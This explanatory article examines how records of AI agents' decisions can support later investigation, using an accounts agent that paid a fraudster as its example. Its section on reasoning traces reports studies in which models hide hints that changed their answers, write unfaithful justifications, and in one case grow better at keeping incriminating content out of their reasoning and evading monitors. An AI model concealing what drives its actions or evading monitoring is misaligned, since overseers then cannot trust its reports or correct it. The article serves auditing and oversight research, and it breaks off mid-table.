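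The paper's running example is an agent that manages network connections with guaranteed limits on delay. The agent's minimum record includes the accepted request, the policy version, the chosen plan, the model version, how fresh the observations were, the authorisation, the effect and the final outcome. It can omit internal prompts and rejected plans.

A similar profile for the accounts agent would show an authorised instruction, a model version, a payment and a confirmation, but not necessarily the five documents. The warning signs wouldn't have expanded the compact capsule, because on 14 March the agent made no retries and the bank confirmed the payment. The firm could fix this by making the context and the search results mandatory for payments to new accounts, but only if it had already recognised missed warnings as a risk.

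Erman and colleagues have not tested the proposal. They plan to compare a full trace, a fixed minimal record and the adaptive capsule on the same workload, in normal conditions and under stress such as a storm of retries. They set out five hypotheses and what would refute each. For instance, the claim about storage fails if the capsule grows nearly as large as the full trace in ordinary use, and the claim about assurance fails if the savings come from losing mandatory evidence. They exclude deliberate fabrication of evidence, so the design doesn't deal with a firm that selects evidence in its own favour.

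### Three precedents

American rules require flight recorders on large turbine-powered airliners to record a specific list of operational parameters, which is set out in eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*. According to the FAA, the American aviation regulator, rules from 1987 required 6, 11 or 17 parameters, depending on when the aircraft was built or its type was approved.

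The FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997) followed the crashes of two Boeing 737s. Both carried flight recorders, but the list of required measurements was too short. Accident investigators had asked for more, including the pilots' control inputs and the positions of the control surfaces. Regulators could extend the list for later flights, but nobody could recover the measurements missing from the two crashes.

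Airliners also carry a cockpit voice recorder, which captures everything its microphones pick up. On certain aircraft it must retain at least the last 25 hours, according to eCFR. Keeping a full record of one channel for a short time suits aviation because investigators normally learn of a crash at once. The accounts firm learned of its loss weeks later, by which time a 25-hour loop would have overwritten the recording from 14 March.

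Brandes explains that when American courts review a government agency's decision, they use the material that was before the agency when it decided, not a record assembled later for the court. They judge the decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time. The agency may elaborate on those reasons but may not supply new ones.

In principle this is a full record of what the agency considered. In practice agencies often leave out internal drafts and advice. Challengers dispute those exclusions, and also whether a document in the agency's files was "before" the people who decided. The memo raises the same problem, since it reached the harness but not the model. If a rule required an agent's record to hold "everything considered", the firm and the supplier would disagree about what counts as "considered".

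United Nations Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can keep their lane without the driver's help. It requires a data storage system that logs listed events, including when the automated system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre, and when the car detects a collision. Each entry gives the event, the time and, where appropriate, the reason. The log can help settle whether the driver or the automated system was in control. It isn't meant to preserve everything the sensors detected, so an investigator would need other data to find out why the system missed a pedestrian.

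Short lists work in cars and aircraft partly because regulators can name the important quantities in advance and every vehicle of a type has roughly the same ones. An agent's important input may be one sentence in any of 40,000 documents. A standard can't specify that sentence in advance, only the places where it might appear, such as the context or the search results.

### Privacy law and court orders

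The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a log that contains information about identifiable people. Under Article 5, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes. The data minimisation principle requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for those purposes. The storage limitation principle allows the organisation to keep the data in identifiable form only for as long as those purposes require.

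These principles conflict with the main argument for a full record, because the possibility that somebody will ask an unforeseen question is hard to present as a specified purpose. Reconstructing disputed payments is such a purpose, and it could justify keeping the context and the search results for as long as a dispute remains likely. A permanent copy of every employee's email would be much harder to justify on the ground that the agent could have searched it. But the data must also be adequate, so minimisation does not justify leaving out information that the log needs to serve its stated purpose.

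*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) treats audit logs themselves as private data, which an operator must minimise, restrict and retain under explicit rules. But the law also sets minimum retention periods for AI logs, and a firm has to satisfy both requirements.

A court can also override a deletion policy. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers, who were suing OpenAI over copyright, wanted the logs as possible evidence. The order covered conversations that users had chosen to delete, and OpenAI objected that the order undermined its privacy commitments to users. The duty to preserve new logs ended that September.

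The accounts firm can keep a promise to delete logs after six months only until somebody sues. Any log it still has then may become evidence, including the parts about people unconnected to the dispute. If the firm never collected those parts, it can't be made to hand them over, but it also can't use them to defend itself.

### Designs between the extremes

Some designs record more when more is at stake. *CUSTOS* (2026), a design for preserving forensic evidence, has routine, targeted and full-memory capture. Its reference size for a full-memory checkpoint is 256 MiB, about three times the size of all 200 contexts stored whole, so taking one at every step would be impractical.

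An operator must choose the tier before knowing whether anything has gone wrong. For payments, it can base that choice on the sum and the newly changed account, which the model's request shows. The harness still holds the context when it receives that request, so it can decide then to keep all of it. To include the earlier search, it would need a temporary buffer of recent steps. The firm could keep the buffer's contents permanently for any payment to a new account and let them expire for routine ones. An action that looked routine but turned out to be harmful would still get the thin record.

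Another option is to store the full record but restrict access to part of it. The everyday log holds actions, times, approvals and hashes, while an encrypted archive holds the contexts and search results, which people can open only for a dispute or an investigation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* can support this separation because it describes an optional event that can store a model's inputs and outputs apart from the ordinary trace.

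If the firm alone holds the key to the sealed archive, it can read the archive before deciding whether to disclose it, or deliberately lose the key to avoid disclosure. An outside custodian reduces that risk but requires trust in another organisation. Sealing doesn't delete the data, so the firm still needs a lawful purpose for keeping it and a deletion date.

Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the link to the next entry. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* requires the operator either to keep integrity proofs for the deleted records or to accept a date before which nobody can verify the chain. Alternatively, if the chain contains only hashes of the encrypted contents, the operator can make one item unreadable by destroying its key, without breaking any links.

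Redaction removes sensitive values before they enter the record and leaves hashes in their place. Halo-record, Kuan's open-source logging package, hashes the arguments of each action and keeps a redacted summary, according to Help Net Security. It redacts by matching patterns for common formats of secrets and personal data, so a password in an unusual format could remain in the summary. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* also allows a policy to redact a field, but only before the system seals the record. Any later correction has to be a new entry that refers to the old one.

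A hash protects a value only if nobody can guess it. Sums up to 100,000 euros have only ten million possible values in cents, so an ordinary computer can quickly hash them all and find the match. The usual remedy is to mix a long random value, called a salt, into each field before hashing it, and to store the salts separately under tighter control. An auditor who has the salt and a copy of the bank's payment order can then confirm the account number, while somebody who steals only the log can't work it out.

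## Does a record of the model's reasoning show why it acted?

A copy of the context would show that the model received five documents at 10:02, but not which of them led it to request the payment. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an auditor would look for the reason in this text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. For the invoice, it might include "the sum matches the purchase order and the supplier record has the new account, so I can pay". But the firm may be unable to obtain the trace, and a trace can leave out the document that changed the output.

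### Who can store the reasoning

The Singapore guidance calls for developers to capture reasoning traces, but a firm that rents its model from a provider often can't. Anthropic's *Thinking*, its documentation for Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw reasoning. An operator can request a summary written by a different model. On Claude 5 and later models, the text field is empty by default. The full reasoning comes back only as an encrypted block, which Anthropic's servers can decrypt but the operator can't. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for the reasoning in a coding agent's session log and finding a 600-character signature with no text.

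OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which the operator can request a summary and an encrypted copy but never receives the raw text. Providers have not always withheld the raw text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Firms that run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can still store the full reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to do this for the company's open-weight models.

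A summary of the reasoning is a poor substitute for the full text because it may omit the remark an auditor needs. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a summary of a long passage about matching sums might still leave out "the account changed last week".

Encryption also leaves a gap in the record of the context. If the model reasons before it searches for documents, the harness sends that reasoning back in encrypted form along with the search results. The server then decrypts the reasoning and adds it to the model's input. The firm can store everything it sent and still be unable to read part of that input.

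### Tests with planted hints

Researchers can test whether a model mentions what influences it by planting an influence and looking for it in the trace. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). When training rewarded the models for following hints, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

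Young ran a larger version on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third that it came from a stolen answer key. In 10,276 of the hinted runs, the model switched to the wrong answer. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the trace as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these runs, and the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 79.4% for the stolen key and 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer.

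These figures don't show that newer models are more open than older ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, against 39% in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge's criteria were broader. A second method of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%, and Young had no human-labelled sample to check which was more accurate.

In a rough keyword count, acknowledgments appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An operator who can store only the final text would lose most of this evidence.

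*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without artificially planted hints. The hint test may be too strict. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showing that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

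### Information that arrives through tools

The accounts agent received its five documents from a search tool, and models seem less likely to disclose information that reaches them this way. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers also included evidence of the user's leanings, putting the same text in either the user's message or a tool result.

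The team counted answers that followed the user's leanings only if the same model had taken no firm position without evidence of those leanings. They then checked whether the trace included a stated decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, this was less common when the evidence came from a tool, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. It was also less common when the models had to infer the user's leanings from raw material, such as emails, than when they received a plain summary.

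Gema and colleagues tested one remedy, which was to instruct the model to name the source of every relevant fact and state how it shaped the answer. They measured how often models followed the user's leanings without saying so, and compared the rate when evidence of those leanings came from tools with the rate when it came from the user's message. The instruction narrowed the gap between the two rates on seven models but widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models became less open about evidence in the user's message.

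These questions were about opinions rather than payments, and another model did the judging. With a second judge, disclosure rates were higher for every model, but the pattern was the same. If the trace for 14 March didn't mention the email that announced the new account, that would be only weak evidence that the email played no part.

### Whether newer models are easier to monitor

Developers also read reasoning traces to catch misbehaviour while an agent is running. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this promising but imperfect in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, and warned that it might not last. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* still treated models' poor control over their own reasoning text as reassuring.

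In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI still concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the reasoning trace.

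The trend may continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that monitoring will become harder as models become more capable, though it relies on proxies it describes as imperfect. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Some experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that new model designs would eventually produce reasoning people can't read at all.

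A trace can also mislead its reader. Exame describes a UK test in which one OpenAI model checked logs of another's violations in a simulation. It missed 19% of the violations when it had only the actions, and 51% when it also had the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of logs or explain why detection fell, and other studies have found cases where the reasoning helped. An auditor could reduce the risk by judging the actions before reading the trace.

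### Measuring use by removing documents

A removal test measures use without relying on anything the model wrote about itself. The auditor takes one document out of the context, runs the call again and compares the probabilities of the output. For output $a$, context $c$ and document $i$, the effect is

$$\Delta_i = P(a \mid c) - P(a \mid c \setminus i)$$

where $c \setminus i$ is the context without that document. Young's paired runs, with and without a hint, are removal tests of a single item.

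Suppose the five documents were a purchase order, a delivery note, a contract, an email announcing the new account, and a supplier record that someone had updated from the email. Given all five, the model requests the payment with probability 0.90. Removing only the purchase order lowers the probability to 0.35, while removing only the delivery note lowers it to 0.89. The effects are 0.55 and 0.01, so the payment depended heavily on the purchase order and hardly at all on the delivery note.

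The method fails when two documents contain the same information. The email and the supplier record both give the new account number, so the model can still find it if one of them is missing, but not if both are.

| Documents in the context | Probability of a payment request | Effect of the removal |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.90 | |
| Without the email | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Without the supplier record | 0.87 | 0.03 |
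| Without both | 0.04 | 0.86 |

The payment depended almost entirely on at least one of the two documents being present, so an auditor who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

A fairer method averages each document's effect over the possible orders of removal. If the auditor removes the email first, its effect is 0.02. If the auditor removes the supplier record first, then removing the email lowers the probability from 0.87 to 0.04, an effect of 0.83. The average is 0.425 for the email, and the same calculation gives 0.435 for the record. The two averages add up to the whole drop of 0.86. This average is the Shapley value from game theory, applied here to two documents while the other three stay in place.

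The number of possible combinations doubles with each added document, so five documents have 32 and 20 have more than a million. An auditor examining a long context would have to test a random sample of combinations or remove related documents as a group.

**Estimating the probabilities.** OpenAI lets developers request the log-probabilities of the text in a reply. If the model reasons first, however, the probability of its final output depends on the particular trace $r$ that it happened to write. The overall probability is an average over every trace it could have written:

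$$P(a \mid c) = \sum_r P(r \mid c)\,P(a \mid c, r)$$

Nobody can list all those traces, so the auditor would run each version of the call many times, with the payment tool disconnected, and count the payment requests. With 100 runs per version, the difference between two probabilities near 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.04. The purchase order's effect of 0.55 would be easy to detect, but the delivery note's effect of 0.01 would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

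Provider restrictions can complicate a test in which an auditor removes a document and reruns the agent. Anthropic's recent models check whether the conversation preceding a block of encrypted reasoning has changed. If the agent read the documents, reasoned through several more steps and then paid, an auditor who removes a document but sends back the later reasoning may get an error. Leaving out that reasoning avoids the error but makes a second change to the context. For some models, the encrypted blocks also work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. In other accounts, the server drops them without an error, so an outside auditor could unknowingly test a different context from the one the agent had.

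Removing the purchase order can also have side effects. The model might stop to ask for one, which would show that it needed some purchase order but not that it relied on the details of this one. Changing the sum on the purchase order and running the call again would test whether the model relied on that sum.

The auditor can also add a document. If adding the memo lowered the probability of payment from 0.90 to 0.05, then without the harness's limit of five documents, the agent would very probably have held the payment and the money would not have been lost. No trace from 14 March could show this, because the model never received the memo.

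### Explanations written afterwards

After discovering the fraud in April, the firm might ask its agent why it paid. The model retains nothing from the March call, so it would base its explanation on whatever the harness supplied, possibly including the fact that the account belonged to a fraudster.

American courts judge a government agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time. Brandes recounts that the Supreme Court justified this rule in 2020 by saying that it makes agencies accountable and spares courts and litigants from having to respond to changing reasons. Brandes applies the same idea to decision records. A record written after the decision may be accurate, but a reader can't distinguish it from a rationalisation.

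Suppose the agent's explanation in April is "I checked the new account against the supplier record". If the March log shows that the supplier record was in the context, the model could have made the comparison, but the explanation doesn't prove that it did. If the log shows no supplier record, the auditor should reject the explanation. Either way, the firm should date the April explanation, store it with the context that produced it, and keep it separate from the payment record.

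Courts let agencies elaborate on their original reasons, but an AI agent's elaboration deserves less trust. An agency has its files and often still has the officials who made the decision. The April call may use the same model weights, but it can access only what the firm stored of the earlier computation, so its explanation is just another interpretation of the log. Running a removal test with the same model would be more useful.

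The legal rule doesn't require proof of what caused a decision, because courts generally don't investigate what officials were thinking. EU law also treats a missing or inadequate statement of reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. In Australia, Brandes notes, written reasons required by statute must set out the findings on material facts and refer to the evidence for them.

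Before the harness executes a payment, a firm could similarly require the model to name the document that supplied the account number and state whether anyone had confirmed the change with the supplier. This statement would be part of the output, so the firm could store it in full even if the provider hid the model's reasoning. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in a reply, so the firm should ask for facts and sources rather than the model's thought process.

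An auditor could check each of those facts. If the model stated that someone had telephoned the supplier and nobody had, the false statement would be a finding, whatever caused the payment. But the auditor couldn't treat the statement as a full list of what influenced the model, because the models in Young's test rarely acknowledged hints in their final answers. Writing the statement before the payment rules out hindsight, but the model can still give a false justification.

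The same limits apply to a full trace. If the trace for 14 March contained "the account changed last week and nobody has confirmed it", it would be good evidence that the model had detected the risk and that anyone monitoring the trace could have seen it before the payment went out. A trace with no such remark would prove very little. Even detailed and plausible reasoning in a trace may not have produced the output. Young describes experiments in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks. If the supplier's lawyer claimed that the email caused the payment, a trace that cited the email would support the claim, but to test it the firm would still need to rerun the call without the email and the supplier record.

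## How much of a decision can be reconstructed from its record?

An investigator can read a record to work out what happened, or use it to run the decision again. Reading demands less because it still works after the provider has withdrawn the model. Researchers have tried to measure how much of a decision each approach can reconstruct, but the evidence is limited. Much of it comes from one independent researcher who tests records with his own software, and little comes from agents doing real work.

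### Six trace formats, one schema

Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, compared sample traces in six formats. They came from Amazon's Bedrock Agents, LangSmith, Anthropic's tool-use interface, OpenAI's Agents software, OpenTelemetry (as Google's agent platform exports it) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools. A program put each trace's entries in time order and grouped them into decisions by linking each tool call to the prompt or plan that led to it. It then looked for evidence of seven properties and graded each one:

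- full, if the trace had complete evidence;
- partial, if the evidence was split or incomplete;
- none, if the trace had no entry of the required kind;
- opaque, if the information existed but outsiders couldn't inspect it.

| Property | Bedrock | LangSmith | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenTelemetry | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Partial |
| Policy applied | Full | Full | None | Full | None | None |
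| Operator's identity | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | None |
| Limits of authority | Full | Full | Full | Full | None | Full |
| Model's reasoning | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque |
| Action taken | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| State afterwards | Full | None | Full | Full | None | Partial |
| Score | 85.7% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 85.7% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

The score counts a full grade as 1, a partial grade as a half and the other two grades as 0, then divides the total by seven. It doesn't show which information is missing. The OpenTelemetry and MCP traces both scored 42.9%, but an auditor could learn the limits of the agent's authority only from the MCP trace and the operator's identity only from the OpenTelemetry trace.

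All six traces showed the action, but only three showed which policy applied to it. The Bedrock sample had a step that named "refund-policy-v3" next to the tool call, so a reader could connect the two. If whoever wrote the sample had left that step out, Bedrock would have scored nothing for policy. The grades therefore reflect the vendor's format, the operator's settings, the program that reads the trace and the choice of sample. The pilot can't separate these, so the grades don't rank the vendors. A firm that uses OpenTelemetry could get a better grade by adding its own fields for policy and authority.

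The gap in reasoning results partly from the pilot's rules, which assign "opaque" to the model's reasoning in every format surveyed and don't count planning steps such as those Bedrock logs. A firm that runs an open-weight model and stores its full reasoning would deserve a better grade, although the stored text still might not show what caused the action.

Solozobov wrote the schema and the software, ran the test alone and had nobody else check the grades. He used one trace per format, each a hand-made example that came with the software and had placeholder times and contents. He writes that a proper benchmark would need 20 to 50 real traces per format and two people to label them. The pilot shows that a trace can record an action and omit the policy behind it, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

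The schema also has only one property for inputs, so a trace of the invoice payment could get the top grade even if it left out the list of 20 results.

### Records that exist but don't answer the question

Firms often treat the existence of a log as proof that they can account for a decision. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, measures how badly this can go wrong. The benchmark has 64 invented cases, made from eight kinds of record in eight conditions each. The kinds include signed chains of delegation, audit ledgers and the logs of firewalls that screen tool calls. In one condition the record is complete. In the others, something is missing or wrong:

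- the evidence of who delegated authority;
- the policy;
- the versions of the model, prompt and tools;
- some of the links between entries;
- everything except the final action;
- everything except paperwork that somebody wrote afterwards;
- agreement about who acted, because the entries contradict each other.

Only the eight complete records are sufficient. The benchmark gives all 64 to several checks, each of which accepts or rejects a record.

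| Check | Records accepted | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | 56 | 48 |
| A record that fits its schema exists | 56 | 48 |
| A signed or chained ledger entry exists | 40 | 32 |
| Four familiar documents all exist | 8 | 0 |
| The format's own validator passes | 8 | 0 |
| A scorer that grades each property | 8 | 0 |

Solozobov reports the errors of the first three checks as 75%, 75% and 50% of all 64 cases. The same errors are 86%, 86% and 57% of the 56 inadequate records. All three checks accepted every record with missing authority, a missing policy or conflicting identities. A firm that only confirmed each month that every payment had a log entry would also miss these defects.

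The last three checks made no errors, so the new scorer has no accuracy advantage over them on this benchmark for a simple verdict. It is also meant to identify what is missing from a record, but it did this much less reliably than it detected inadequate records. It judged individual properties correctly only 56.25% of the time, and its worst result was 25%, for what the agent had requested, been allowed to do and actually done.

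The benchmark's defects and correct answers came from the same set of rules. Two labelling passes agreed perfectly, but both applied those rules mechanically, so their agreement doesn't show whether human auditors would give the same labels. The error rates also depend on the mix of defects, which may be very different in real firms. Still, the benchmark shows, as Brandes's near-empty record does, that passing a check on form isn't enough.

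### What OpenClaw leaves on the disk

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* examined working software instead of invented traces. The software was OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on its user's own machine and takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The researchers installed it on a virtual computer, had it carry out a series of actions, and copied the disk after each one. They compared successive copies to find which files each action had changed, and read the source code to work out what those files meant.

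| Files | What an investigator can find | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | Messages, tool calls, results, and any reasoning the provider returned | The exact context of each call |
| Memory and profile files | What the agent had stored about its user and work | Earlier versions |
| Settings and their backups | Model, channels and permissions | The exact settings between two backups |
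| Session index | Sometimes, the names and lengths of files added to the context | The text of those files, and the lists for earlier calls |
| Runtime logs | When tools started and stopped, and which tools the model could call | Anything more than about a day old |

The transcripts contain the most information. Each tool call has an identifier that links it to its result, so an investigator could match the payment request to the bank's confirmation. If the accounts agent had run on OpenClaw and its search tool had returned all 20 results, the transcript would probably contain the memo too.

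OpenClaw doesn't save the context it assembles for each call. An investigator has to rebuild it from the transcript, the memory files and the settings, any of which may have changed since.

Edits are a particular problem because the memory consists of plain text files that both the agent and its user can change. When the agent edits a file with its own tools, the transcript records the operation and the new text, and an investigator can often work back to the earlier version. The transcript doesn't record edits that a person makes directly. Suppose the agent's memory included the line "confirm changed accounts by telephone" on 14 March, and an employee removed it in April. An investigator who later read the file might conclude that the agent had never received this instruction. The modification time would show only that the file had been changed.

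Once OpenClaw has summarised part of a conversation, an investigator can no longer assume that the model received an earlier message in full, even if the transcript still has the original.

When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript and leaves it on the disk. But it removes runtime logs more than 24 hours old, usually the next time it starts. Those logs contain the best evidence of which tools the model could call during a given run. For a payment on 14 March, that evidence could be gone by the 16th, weeks before the firm learned of the fraud.

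A transcript can also mislead someone who reads it in isolation. OpenClaw's main agent can start a subagent for part of a task, and the subagent's transcript labels the main agent's instructions as messages from the "user". An investigator who had only that file might blame an employee for an instruction that no person wrote. The investigator could normally catch the mistake by checking the main agent's transcript, which records when the agent started the subagent and what task it assigned.

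With some models, the user sees only the final answer, while the transcript also contains reasoning and tool results. A manager who followed the invoice in a chat app might therefore have seen much less than the transcript contains. This matters if the firm argues that a person was supervising the agent.

The study covered one version of OpenClaw on one operating system. It examined only the disk, not working memory or network traffic, and didn't test how long the evidence survives in normal use. Other agents may leave less evidence. The study cites earlier work in which Walker and colleagues examined AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building groups of agents, and recovered neither the models' reasoning nor structured records of tool calls.

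### What a replay needs

Replay is more demanding because everything that affects the result has to be available again. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) lists six preconditions for rerunning a recorded decision under changed conditions. The table applies them to the invoice and to a log made with OpenTelemetry's default settings.

| Precondition | For the invoice | In a default log? |
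|---|---|---|
| The exact model version | The version that handled the call at 10:02 | Only if the model's name identifies a fixed version |
| The full decision context | The instructions, the five documents, the tool definitions and any stored memory | No |
| Control of randomness | The temperature and seed, or a statement of how much the outputs vary | In part |
| What the monitor saw | The manager's approval screen, or the input to any program that checked the payment | No |
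| Permissions and policy | The spending limit and the rule on changed accounts | No |
| A way to recreate the environment | A harmless copy of the payment tool, in the state it was in at 10:02 | No |

Which of the six an investigator needs depends on the question. The first three are enough to repeat the model's own step. The fourth is needed to determine whether the manager would have stopped the payment with more information on the screen, and the last two to determine whether the harness would have let the payment through and what would have happened next.

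A record that met all six preconditions could still fail to reveal the memo, because replaying the decision with the same five documents would show only how the model behaves without the warning.

Solozobov reports that none of the four traces he scored met the preconditions. Three were real: a donated coding session, a web-research task and a test log from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. All three included a model's name but not its exact version. The fourth was an artificial example he built to score well.

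This result is weaker than it sounds, because nobody in the study tried to replay a trace. The software checked each trace only for the model version, notes on policy and replay, and a reference back to the original run. It didn't test whether the context was complete or whether anyone could recreate the environment. No trace could have passed, because the software never grades the notes on policy and replay above "partial". The people who published the real traces also hadn't prepared them for replay. The missing model versions are still a useful finding, since a missing version is enough to prevent an exact replay.

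### Why the same input can give a different output

Even if the firm met the preconditions and ran the call again, the model might still ask for confirmation instead of requesting the payment, for several reasons.

A replay can differ from the original even when the record is perfect, because the model normally samples its output at random. Fixing the random seed can make the samples repeatable, and setting the temperature to zero makes the model take the most probable token each time, but a replay can still differ for other reasons.

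**Batching and hardware.** Providers process many customers' requests together, and the batch size can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A difference this small usually doesn't change the output, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first. The model then generates every later token from different text. Running the model on a different type of chip can have the same effect.

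A provider may point an existing model name at new weights, or stop offering the old ones. Nobody outside the provider can then repeat the call, however good the record is. A firm that runs an open-weight model can avoid this by keeping a copy of the weights.

On a second run, the harness may assemble a different context because a memory file has changed, or an outside service may return a different answer. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* lists both, along with sampling, as reasons why OpenClaw left different traces when the researchers repeated the same action. Asked to set a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file of periodic tasks. An investigator who knew only about the scheduled jobs could look in the wrong place and conclude that the agent had never set the reminder. Configuration files, stored credentials and folder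 layouts stayed the same across runs.

Small differences add up over a long run. If each of 20 model calls has a 98% chance of producing the same request as before, given that all the earlier ones matched, the chance of reproducing the whole run is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

An investigator can replay each call separately from its own recorded context, so that an early difference between the replay and the original doesn't carry into later calls. This requires recording the context of every call, not just the first.

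A single replay therefore proves little in either direction, and the investigator should run the call many times. Suppose the model requests the payment in none of 100 runs. If the true probability were 5%, this would happen only about 0.6% of the time:

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

So either the original request was a rare event, or something in the replay differs from the original run on 14 March. The provider may have changed the model, or the recorded context may not be the one the model received. Replay can therefore expose a faulty record, although it can't identify the fault. A match is weaker evidence about the record, because a model may well request the same payment from a slightly different context.

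### Stored results or fresh tool calls

For a run with several steps, the investigator also has to decide whether the harness should answer a tool call with the result it stored on 14 March or call the tool again.

Stored results keep everything outside the model the same. A fresh search uses today's index, in which somebody may have deleted the memo or filed ten new ones about the fraud. If the model then holds the payment, the investigator can't tell whether the model or the index made the difference. A fresh call to the payment tool could send another 48,200 euros, so that tool needs a stand-in that returns a realistic confirmation without moving any money.

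The right choice depends on the question.

| Question | What the replay should use |
|---|---|
| Would the model request this payment again? | The five stored documents |
| Would it have paid if it had received the warning? | The five stored documents and a stored copy of the memo |
| Would a better query have found the memo? | A new search of the index as it stood at 10:02 |
| Would the agent make the same mistake now? | A fresh search of today's index |

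Stored results cover only the calls made in the original run. If the replayed model searches for "changed bank details", a query the original run never made, the harness has no result to return. The investigator can stop there and report that the runs diverged, or continue with a copy of the index from the date of the original run. Continuing with today's index would mix evidence from two dates.

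The stored results must also include failures. If the first search on 14 March had timed out and the second had succeeded, a replay that returned only the successful result would give the model an easier task than the original.

Replay is much simpler when no model is involved. Faramesh can rerun past authorisation decisions against a changed policy, as can the commercial products from Styra and Permit.io that Solozobov describes. The firm could not use any of them to find out what the model would have done after a refusal.

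### Comparing two runs

Two runs can end in the same decision for different reasons. *DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from purchasing. In one run, the agent reads a current alert about a supplier, applies a valid policy, gets a successful answer from the budget system and sends its recommendation to an authorised manager. In the other, the alert is out of date, the budget system times out and somebody approves the purchase through an informal override. Both runs return "approve", so a log of outcomes would not distinguish them.

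Their system stores each decision as a graph. The points are items such as documents, rules, tool calls and people, and the links show which item led to which. The system copies this graph into an isolated "twin", reruns the decision there under the original conditions or with one condition changed, and compares the resulting graph with the original.

The paper gives an exact test for whether an action $a$ can be reconstructed from its recorded path $\mathcal{T}$:

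$$\text{Recon}(\mathcal{T},a)=1 \iff \big[\forall R_j\ \exists v \in \text{Anc}(a): \phi(v)\in R_j\big] \wedge \text{Outcome}(\mathcal{T},a)=1 \wedge \big[\forall c \in C(a): c(\mathcal{T})=1\big]$$

Each $R_j$ is a required kind of item, $\text{Anc}(a)$ is the set of items that led to the action, and $\phi(v)$ is the kind of item $v$ is. The first condition requires the path to include at least one item of every required kind. The second requires the outcome to be recorded or marked as pending. The third requires the path to satisfy every additional constraint $c$, for example that a rule was in force at the time.

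A minimal list of required items includes the matter to decide, a piece of evidence, a rule or piece of knowledge, an agent or tool call, an authorised actor and a grant of authority. The record of the invoice payment could pass this test with the invoice, one purchase order, the payment policy, the payment call, the accounts agent and its delegated authority. Because the test requires only some of the evidence, the missing memo would not change the result unless the firm added a constraint about search results.

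Pang and colleagues sort the differences between two runs into four classes:

- benign, if the differences don't affect any rule, authority, required evidence or outcome;
- material, if they do;
- critical, if they break a mandatory requirement;
- unresolved, if the evidence can't support a verdict.

They then planted 300 differences, of which 90 should have come out as unresolved, and gave the system three amounts of information.

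| Information available | Unresolved cases identified |
|---|---|
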